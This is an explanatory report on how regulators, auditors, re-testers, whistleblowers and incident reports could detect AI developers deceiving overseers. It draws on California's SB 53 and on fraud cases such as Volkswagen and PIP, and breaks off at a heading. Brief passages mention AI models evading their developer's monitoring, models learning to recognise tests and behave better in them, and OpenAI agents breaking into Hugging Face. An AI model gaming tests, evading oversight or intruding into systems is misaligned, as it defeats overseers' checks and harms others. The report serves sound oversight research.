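# Detecting Deception by AI Developers: Whistleblowers, Independent Re-testing, Incident Reports, Monitoring and Audits

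## What oversight of AI developers must detect, and who could detect it

Oversight of AI developers means checking whether the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, understand and control the dangers of those models. Government agencies, outside auditors, academic researchers and journalists all do some of this work, and almost all of them start from evidence that the developer produced. The company trains the model, designs most of the safety tests, runs them on its own machines and writes up the results, and overseers seldom have a second source to check the write-up against. Anthropic itself wrote in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

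### What developers hand over

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets out fairly exactly what a regulator gets. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, which contains the company's own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide to the act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says this report summarizes the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations and the company's countermeasures. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of serious incidents and periodic summaries of how the company rates the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a risk of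 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. New York's RAISE Act has much the same requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds a detailed report on each model that goes on the market.

Little of AI developers' test data reaches the regulator. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the American and European rules and finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both call for confidential risk summaries but not for the evaluation data behind them. Neither act provides for independent verification. The paper contrasts this with oversight in two older industries. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies file trial protocols and results with the federal drug regulator before and during testing.

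California also sets no standard for the disclosures. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, so a report with little detail may well comply. Outsiders cannot get the missing information through public records requests, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and covered employees' whistleblower reports.

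Better access reduces the problem but does not remove it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI automating research in a February 2026 Anthropic risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had more to work from than SB 53 gives a state agency, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but these also came from Anthropic. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public material.

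Defenders of the Californian approach call it "trust but verify", a principle that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* before the act passed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. As Kwon and Casper read it, the statute so far trusts companies but provides for little checking, and the state government seems to agree that more is needed. A November 18 press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out recommendations for state-set baseline standards and mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment,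 none of which is law yet. California has recently enacted two bills on auditing: SB 813, which creates a class of accredited auditors, and AB 1405, which registers auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

### Error, omission and deception

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, based on a test in which staff sent the model 2,000 such requests and it refused all but 20. After the test but before the release, engineers retrained the model to refuse fewer harmless questions, and the version that customers use blocks only 90% of dangerous requests. It answers 10,000 of every 100,000 dangerous requests, while a reader of the report would expect 1,000. An overseer would need to detect that the published figure is accurate only for the tested model,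 which customers cannot use.

The 99% figure may have been published because the people who wrote the report never heard about the late retraining, which would be an honest but serious error. They may have left out which version they tested because nobody thought it mattered, an omission that may or may not be innocent. Or someone may have known that the released version did worse and let the figure stand so that the regulator would rely on it. This last case is deception of an overseer, which means knowingly giving an overseer false, rigged or incomplete evidence. An omission becomes deception when the person responsible knows that the missing fact makes the evidence misleading.

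The published number is the same whether or not the company's staff knew it was wrong for the released model. A second test can show that it is wrong, which is what an overseer needs to learn to protect the public. To decide whether to believe the company's other reports, the overseer needs to learn what staff knew and when, which takes messages, dated test logs or a witness. The difference also matters legally. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The act also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review, but in practice the developer is the first to judge whether a retraining was substantial.

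Deception by a developer is a different problem from deception by its model. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the model fools the company's tests, the company may pass false results to the state in good faith. But a company that discovers its model has been gaming the tests, and reports the old results anyway, has deceived its overseer. Detecting a model's deception is a technical task for people who can inspect the model, while detecting a company's deception takes records, witnesses and second opinions.

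### Five detection channels

A detection channel is a route by which false or missing evidence can reach someone able to act on it. An engineer who knows the truth becomes a channel only if someone such as a regulator, board member or journalist hears it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and adverse event reporting as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose. Audits commissioned by developers and monitoring of models in use bring the number of channels to five, any of which might reveal the truth about the 99% claim.

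In a developer-arranged audit, an outside body checks the company's claims on terms that the company has at least partly set. The auditors may be skilled and entirely honest. The developer can still control:

- the auditor, including whether to hire the same one again
- the date, and so whether the audit falls before or after late changes
- the version of the model that the auditor tests
- the documents and staff available to the auditor
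- what the public gets to read afterwards

A developer can protect the 99% figure just by choosing which version auditors test. Auditors who receive the earlier model will send it dangerous requests, see about 99% of them blocked and confirm the claim. To detect the switch, they would have to demand proof that the model they are testing is the one on sale, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be much more likely to notice the switch, though the company would presumably still choose whom to let in.

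In an independent re-test, researchers choose the model and method instead of the developer. They open ordinary accounts, or get access another way, and send their own dangerous requests to the version on sale. With 200 requests, they would expect 2 failures if the company's figure held, and they would see about 20, far too many to be chance. Smaller discrepancies are harder to detect. If the released version blocked 98% of requests, they would expect 4 failures in 200 instead of 2, and would need roughly 800 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The company can also reply, often correctly, that the researchers' requests were not like its own, and no re-test can establish what the company's staff knew.

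Insiders can detect deception. An engineer on the release team may know that the safety team tested an earlier version of the model and that the later version did worse, and may even have the message in which a manager decided not to update the report. Nobody outside the company has such direct evidence of intent. But in a large company the testing and release teams may not talk much, so no single employee knows both facts, and anyone who does could lose their career by reporting them. SB 53 protects employees who report a false statement to the authorities, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it does not protect the contractors and outside evaluators on whom companies often rely for safety testing.

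Incident reports notify an authority that something has gone wrong. The weakened safeguards would lead to a report only if somebody obtained dangerous help, used it and did damage above the legal threshold, and if the developer then traced the damage to its model. The threshold is high. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the event did not meet it. Investigators who receive a report have an advantage over auditors because they start from a specific harm and can work back to the model version that was running at the time.

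That leaves monitoring after release, which means watching how a model behaves in use through the developer's logs, users' complaints, or posts by people who have got past the safeguards. The logs could show the drop from 99% to 90% of attempts blocked within days, if the company samples and grades conversations. Outsiders would find the drop harder to detect because they see successes without knowing the number of attempts. A hundred published examples of dangerous answers could come from 10,000 attempts on a model that blocks 99%, or from 1,000 attempts on one that blocks 90%.

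All this assumes that outsiders can use a released version of the model. Developers also use models internally, before releasing them or without ever releasing them, often in a "helpful-only" form trained to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper observe that this internal deployment produces no user reports, press coverage or independent research. Overseers then can't use re-tests or public monitoring, and have to rely on audits the company arranges, incident reports it files, and its staff.

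### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at tasks) or other material modification. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties, including the safety framework.

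By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) operations, or 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If its developer then used 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.01 × 10^26, putting the model over the threshold.

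In a rare disclosure on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it seems comparable with the statute's count.

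Anthropic may still be covered by the law. Kaplan wrote "most", and a single qualifying run makes a company a frontier developer, even if the run is unfinished or the model never goes on sale. A commenter replying to backslashN inferred that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, but the company has not said so. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may have qualified without outsiders knowing.

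The disclosure matters more for particular models. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on it even if Anthropic is a covered developer. If the invented 99% figure had concerned such a model, SB 53 would not have required a report on that model. A company that trained only such models could compete near the frontier without being covered by the act. Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

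Outsiders also mostly rely on the developer to learn whether it is covered. California has no register of covered companies, Kwon and Casper note, while New York's act requires registration. In March 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic had contacted an outside writer to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. The commenter who replied to backslashN had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the first Opus 4 models, and after Kaplan's post tried to work out how the true figure might be four times lower. Few outsiders could tell if a company misstated its computing, though none of this is a reason to doubt Kaplan. California's Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

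## What exposed deception in product certification

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical implants have supplied safety evidence to overseers for decades, and some of them have cheated. Before or during sale, their products had to satisfy a certifier, a public or private body that checks products against rules. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with silicone it had not declared. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly in emissions tests and pollute on the road. Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, rigged crash tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner while some FAA staff did not know how a crucial piece of its flight software worked, and people still disagree about whether Boeing deceived the agency or the agency did its job badly.

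| Case | What the certifier saw | What the certifier did not know | Who or what exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | A file naming a medical gel, and the factory on visits that PIP expected | Most implants contained a gel made from industrial silicone | Surgeons, a tip with photographs, then the French regulator | About 9 years from the French launch |
| Volkswagen diesels | Results from a published laboratory test | Software weakened the pollution controls on the road | University researchers, US regulators, then an employee | 6 to 7 years from the first cars |
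| Daihatsu cars | Test cars and test reports that Daihatsu prepared | Staff had altered some cars and falsified some data | An insider, then an outside committee | Up to 34 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX (contested) | Boeing's account of the flight software | Some FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful | Two crashes, then Boeing's internal documents | 19 months from approval to the first crash |

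### PIP: expected visits and chosen specimens

European law let medical device makers choose the private body that would certify their devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified the factory's quality system and later the design of the implants. The design file named a medical gel from NuSil. TÜV's auditors came about once a year, on a schedule PIP could predict. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), an account of the affair by the French medical regulator Afssaps, lists conclusions for 12 audits between July 1997 and January 2010, all favourable. The last audit ended seven weeks before French inspectors discovered that PIP had been mixing its own gel, partly from a product meant for protecting electronics.

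The regulator, Afssaps, had missed the fraud too. When its inspectors visited in June 2001, they found only NuSil gel, though PIP had mixed one batch in the wrong proportions. Afssaps then asked PIP to send five implants for laboratory analysis. The results were similar to those for other manufacturers' implants and pointed to NuSil gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, said in 2010 that the company had always used its own gel in its smooth and textured implants, so the five specimens were probably not typical.

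Surgeons began to notice early ruptures and filed 8 reports on PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon emailed Afssaps in November 2008, wrote again eleven months later and got an answer in March 2010. In November 2009, an expert who sat on a government safety committee passed on a tip with photographs of containers that did not hold NuSil gel, one of them labelled with PIP's name and address. Afssaps questioned the company, found its answers inconsistent and decided to inspect.

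Afssaps gave PIP five days' notice even of this inspection, because its inspection unit did not yet suspect fraud. But the inspector received a photograph of the undeclared material the day before the visit and discovered the fraud on the second day. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors came across six discarded containers of industrial silicone. Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more than arriving unannounced. Afssaps doubted that a surprise visit would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud, though the agency was defending its own record and nobody had tried one. It still recommended unannounced inspections, and also comparing the raw materials a factory buys with the products it finishes. PIP would have had difficulty passing such a comparison, because it could hardly have bought enough NuSil gel for all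 the implants it sold.

Other warnings did not reach the French regulator, Afssaps. US officials inspected PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter, which PIP left out when it described its American business to Afssaps the next year. Twenty-eight people filed complaints in England in 2006 alleging that PIP's implants had weak shells, but the French authorities did not hear of the complaints at the time.

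### Volkswagen: a test that the car could recognise

American regulators approved new cars mainly on the results of a laboratory test that the manufacturer ran. The car stood on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. From 2006, Volkswagen's engineers designed software to recognise that pattern. Volkswagen later admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, that its cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx) under test but sometimes emitted 35 times the limit on the road. Software of this kind is called a defeat device.

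Two routine testing programmes did not reveal Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to re-test some cars after sale and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. According to a presentation by Thiruvengadam (2019), the ICCT wanted to use cars built for the stricter US market to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean. It was not looking for fraud in the US. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* showed one car emitting 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road and another emitting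 5 to 20 times the limit. Both met the limit in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB). A third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, which made it hard to argue that the standard was impossible to meet.

The difference between road and laboratory emissions did not prove intent, and Volkswagen exploited this. For over a year after the researchers submitted their report in May 2014, company employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that they knew did not address the cause. CARB and the EPA ran more tests, asked narrower questions and threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would continue the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently in tests.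 The company formally admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies covering about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Testing exposed deception about Volkswagen's larger, 3-litre engines that asking the company had not. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve new models with these engines until Audi, which belongs to Volkswagen, confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller ones. Audi's staff falsely assured CARB of this on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In September, after Volkswagen's admission, the regulators started testing cars with driving patterns that carmakers could not predict. By November 2 CARB (2015) had written to Volkswagen that two models with the larger engine behaved like the cars with known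 defeat devices. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi conceded the point on November 19.

### Daihatsu: cheating that the product did not reveal

Daihatsu developed some of the cars that Toyota sold under its own name and ran their certification tests. In April 2023 someone reported internally that staff had altered the inside lining of front doors for side-collision tests. Within the month Daihatsu (2023) confirmed this for four models, which had sold 88,123 cars in total. On May 15 it appointed a committee of outside legal and technical experts, 貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山, to investigate, according to their report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023). Four days later Daihatsu announced that an internal check of its certification work had found another rigged side-collision test, according to Toyota's *Notice of Wrongdoing by Daihatsu in Collision Tests*. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities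 by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that by December the committee had found 174 more irregularities, affecting 64 models and 3 engines. The earliest dated from 1989, Fortune (2023) reported, and they became more frequent from 2014.

MLIT's *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024), a corrective order from Japan's transport ministry, states that in some of these tests Daihatsu presented government examiners with cars it had altered, so that they differed from the cars in the application. In other cases, staff wrote false test reports or manipulated data. The committee concluded that deceptions inside the company "would not be detected", as quoted in AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*.

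Most of the Daihatsu cars involved may have been good enough to pass honestly. MLIT's notice, *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), covers 142 irregularities in applications for Japanese approval. Daihatsu rechecked them and reported that in 141 cases the vehicle met the standard or the declared figure was valid. That claim comes from a company that had just admitted to false reports, but if it is right, outsiders who bought and crash-tested the same models would almost always have seen them pass, and would not have learned that Daihatsu was cheating its certifier.

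Many insiders at Volkswagen knew about the defeat device software, but for nine years none of them told US regulators. Engineers objected to it in 2006, and others raised concerns when the company refined it in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors overruled them, and two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. An employee spoke to the regulator only after the road tests, when the regulator was close to blocking new sales.

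### Boeing: deception or weak oversight?

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an older airliner, so that pilots could switch to it with little new training. The flight computer had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail much further. The FAA staff who set training requirements did not know about the change, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

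Congress and federal prosecutors then obtained Boeing's internal documents. In messages from 2016, the company's chief technical pilot for the aircraft wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS.

Those who believe Boeing deceived regulators cite its January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. In return, prosecutors accepted that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it.

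Those who see the FAA as a weak regulator point out that it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers said they did not. If so, the information reached the agency but not the people who needed it. The chief technical pilot's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

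The congressional committee that investigated the crashes blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's oversight. The two explanations call for different remedies. The FAA needed sources that Boeing did not control if Boeing hid the change, and better ways to share and understand evidence if the agency lost track of information it already had.

### What made the checks fail

In the three proven frauds, the maker could prepare for the check. PIP knew roughly when auditors would come and sent its own specimens to the regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen knew the exact speeds of the emissions test. Daihatsu prepared the cars that examiners saw. The 737 MAX is a less similar case because the FAA's problem was its limited knowledge of the design, but the FAA also depended largely on what the maker told it.

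Exposure usually began with evidence that managers at the company did not control: ruptured implants, emissions on a public road, an employee's report, a crash. But four scandals cannot show that routine audits are nearly useless or that only outsiders and informants find fraud, because a history of famous scandals leaves out the cheating that audits deter or catch early. Suppose that 100 makers are tempted to cheat, and that routine audits deter 80 of them and catch 15 early, while 5 get away with it for years. The history would include only those 5, even though audits had stopped the other 95. Nobody knows the real numbers. The record also leaves out frauds that nobody has ever exposed, which outsiders and insiders may also be bad at finding. Broader studies of who detects fraud, covered in the next section, reduce the bias toward famous scandals but still miss unexposed fraud.

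Regulators have also found many cases themselves. Yacobucci writes that the EPA has repeatedly found manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s. For example, it accused Volkswagen in 1973 and seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. After the PIP scandal, Afssaps inspected six other manufacturers of breast implants, sent formal notices to two of them and drafted a decision against a third for not declaring major changes to its certifier.

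A careful reader can sometimes find the problem in the maker's own documents. Toyota Industries, which makes engines for forklifts and other vehicles, traced the discovery of its certification problems to a question from the EPA in late 2020 about durability data it had already submitted. While answering, the company found reasons to doubt its tests, and outside lawyers then found possible violations in its Japanese applications. At PIP, the maker's own incident reports raised the reported rupture rate for its silicone implants sold in France. By 2009 the rate was 0.11% based on surgeons' reports alone, but 0.61% when Afssaps included PIP's reports. Afssaps attributed the difference to PIP reporting more than its competitors did, which was reasonable at the time because most of them reported nothing.

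In most of these cases, regulators learned where to look from outside evidence, then used powers that outsiders lacked. This is a narrower conclusion than that audits fail. West Virginia University could measure Volkswagen's emissions but had no power to withhold approval from the company's next models. Similarly, the person who supplied the photographs of PIP's containers could not seal the factory's stock. Daihatsu is an exception, because the insider's report led the company to investigate itself before the ministry stepped in.

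### How far the analogy with AI holds

AI developers have the same opportunities to prepare for a check. Many safety tests use published questions, and a developer could train its model to do well on those specific questions. If it knows which accounts belong to evaluators, it could give those accounts stricter safeguards than customers get, which would amount to a defeat device. It can also choose which version of the model is tested, as in the invented 99% example, where auditors could receive a safer version than the one on sale.

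Outsiders who re-test AI models are in a weaker position than the West Virginia team. A carmaker doesn't control a car on a public road, but most leading AI models run on the developer's own computers, so every question in a re-test passes through the company's systems. Researchers can pose as ordinary customers, but they can't take a copy of the model to examine themselves. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their files.

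A discrepancy between an AI model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use would also be weaker evidence that the company intended to deceive. At Volkswagen, somebody had to write the defeat device, and engineers had discussed it in emails and meetings. An AI model can learn during training to recognize tests and behave better in them, without anybody at the company having planned it.

Outsiders may have less time to detect deception by an AI developer than by a manufacturer. PIP sold undeclared gel for about nine years, and Volkswagen kept its defeat device through several model years, which gave outsiders many chances to notice. When the West Virginia team submitted its report, a year after finishing its measurements in May 2013, the cars still had the same fault. An AI developer may change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions from week to week. By the time a slow study appears,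 the version it tested may no longer exist, and the company can say, perhaps truthfully, that it has fixed the problem. Outsiders could not check that claim without dated copies of each version.

Car and implant regulators could also check their findings against a fixed standard. The NOx limit was a number, and PIP's file named a particular gel, so a laboratory could establish a breach. SB 53 sets no such standard for AI models, so when a re-test contradicts a developer's figure, there is no official test to resolve the disagreement. California also has less leverage than CARB had in 2015. Volkswagen ended its concealment when it risked losing permission to sell its next models, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model.

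## Studies of who detects fraud and when auditors tell the truth

A few famous product scandals cannot show how often checks fail. Researchers in other fields have measured how often auditors file false reports when the audited company pays them, and have recorded who exposed more than 2,000 frauds. None studied AI developers. The closest comparison to audits arranged by AI developers is an experiment on factories in western India.

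### Paid auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate.

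Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered audit results unreliable before the study began. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

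With the regulator's help, the team ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. At the 233 plants:

- the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit
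- engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some of the plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same chimney or drain, one from an auditor the plant had hired and one from an engineer with no stake in the result. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just under it. The engineers found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in the narrow band.

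The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings were false passes.

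The reform cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still shaded their reports, putting 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulates, where the engineers found 14%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come just from better firms joining the reformed system.

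Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

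Because the researchers assigned plants at random, they can say that the package caused the change, though not how much each part contributed. No other study in this section can establish cause as firmly. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped, but every auditor at those plants became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher pay and keep inventing numbers, and re-measurement would do less if plants could still hire a firm known for leniency. The test also lasted only two years, and the engineers might in time have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

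A government could copy much of this for AI. It could choose evaluators by lot from an accredited list, pay them from a levy on developers and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Duflo and colleagues put the cost in Gujarat at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. The engineers there could expose false readings because they followed the same procedures as the auditors and measured quantities with legal limits. Without a similar standard for AI safety tests, a second team could seldom show that the first had misreported. But publishing the test method would let developers prepare for it, as Volkswagen did. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organizations can examine a frontier model in depth.

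### Who exposed large corporate frauds

The Gujarat study is about how to make one channel more honest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) compared channels in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004, and kept only those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. A few more filters left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom.

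They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first forced the problem into the open. This was often somebody other than the person whom the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors made the disclosure. The other 152 divide as follows, leaving out a few small categories:

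| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more cases than any other group, but still only about one in six. Their true share may be higher, because a case in which an employee secretly tipped off a reporter would be listed under the news media. The media's share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by their fines and settlements, presumably because bigger scandals make better stories. The media might therefore help expose deception by AI developers, which attract a great deal of press attention.

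Auditors exposed fewer cases than reporters did, even though they had legal duties and inside access. The reason may be, as in Gujarat, that auditors depend on the firms they audit for business. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client was exposed by someone else. The researchers found no clear sign that the auditors who exposed fraud won new clients to make up for the loss.

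These incentives changed after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the power to hire and dismiss auditors from managers to independent directors, and new auditing standards made auditors more responsible for finding fraud. Auditors' share of the exposed cases rose from 6% to 24%. Several reforms arrived together, so nobody can tell which of them worked, and unusually high public suspicion in those years may also have contributed. Still, the rise is evidence against the view that auditors inevitably miss fraud. The same act protected employees who reported accounting fraud, but employees' share of the exposed cases fell from 18% to 13%. With so few cases, the fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign that protection alone brought more employees forward.

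The 216 cases are allegations. Companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing, so the sample probably mixes deception with negligence and some honest mistakes. Like the record of product scandals, the sample leaves out frauds that companies stopped early or that nobody has exposed, so it can't show what share of all frauds comes to light.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Fourteen years later, the same economists estimated how much fraud goes undetected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms in the United States, after the Enron scandal. About a fifth of large listed companies had been Andersen clients and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, and reporters and short sellers were searching the same companies for similar fraud.

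Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared how often frauds were exposed at Andersen's former clients and at other companies, counting only frauds that began before scrutiny of the former clients increased. Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of the former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of the other companies. If the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud, at least 3% of the other companies had also been committing it, and ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of those companies.

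The real data gave about the same answer. Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Different definitions of misconduct gave figures from 29% to 52%. The true detection rate could be lower because the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. They estimate that 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, where "fraud" again means alleged fraud.

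The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. This is more plausible than the firm's collapse suggests, because earlier research had found that its clients corrected their accounts no more often than similar companies with other auditors. A larger problem with applying the estimate to AI developers is that it describes companies with published accounts, compulsory audits, a federal regulator and investors who make money by finding lies. A false claim about a model's safeguards might not affect a share price, so short sellers and analysts would have little reason to look for it. One in three could therefore be too optimistic for AI developers, or too pessimistic if safety researchers and the press watch the few leading AI companies more closely than anyone watches a typical large firm.

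### Tips and external audits

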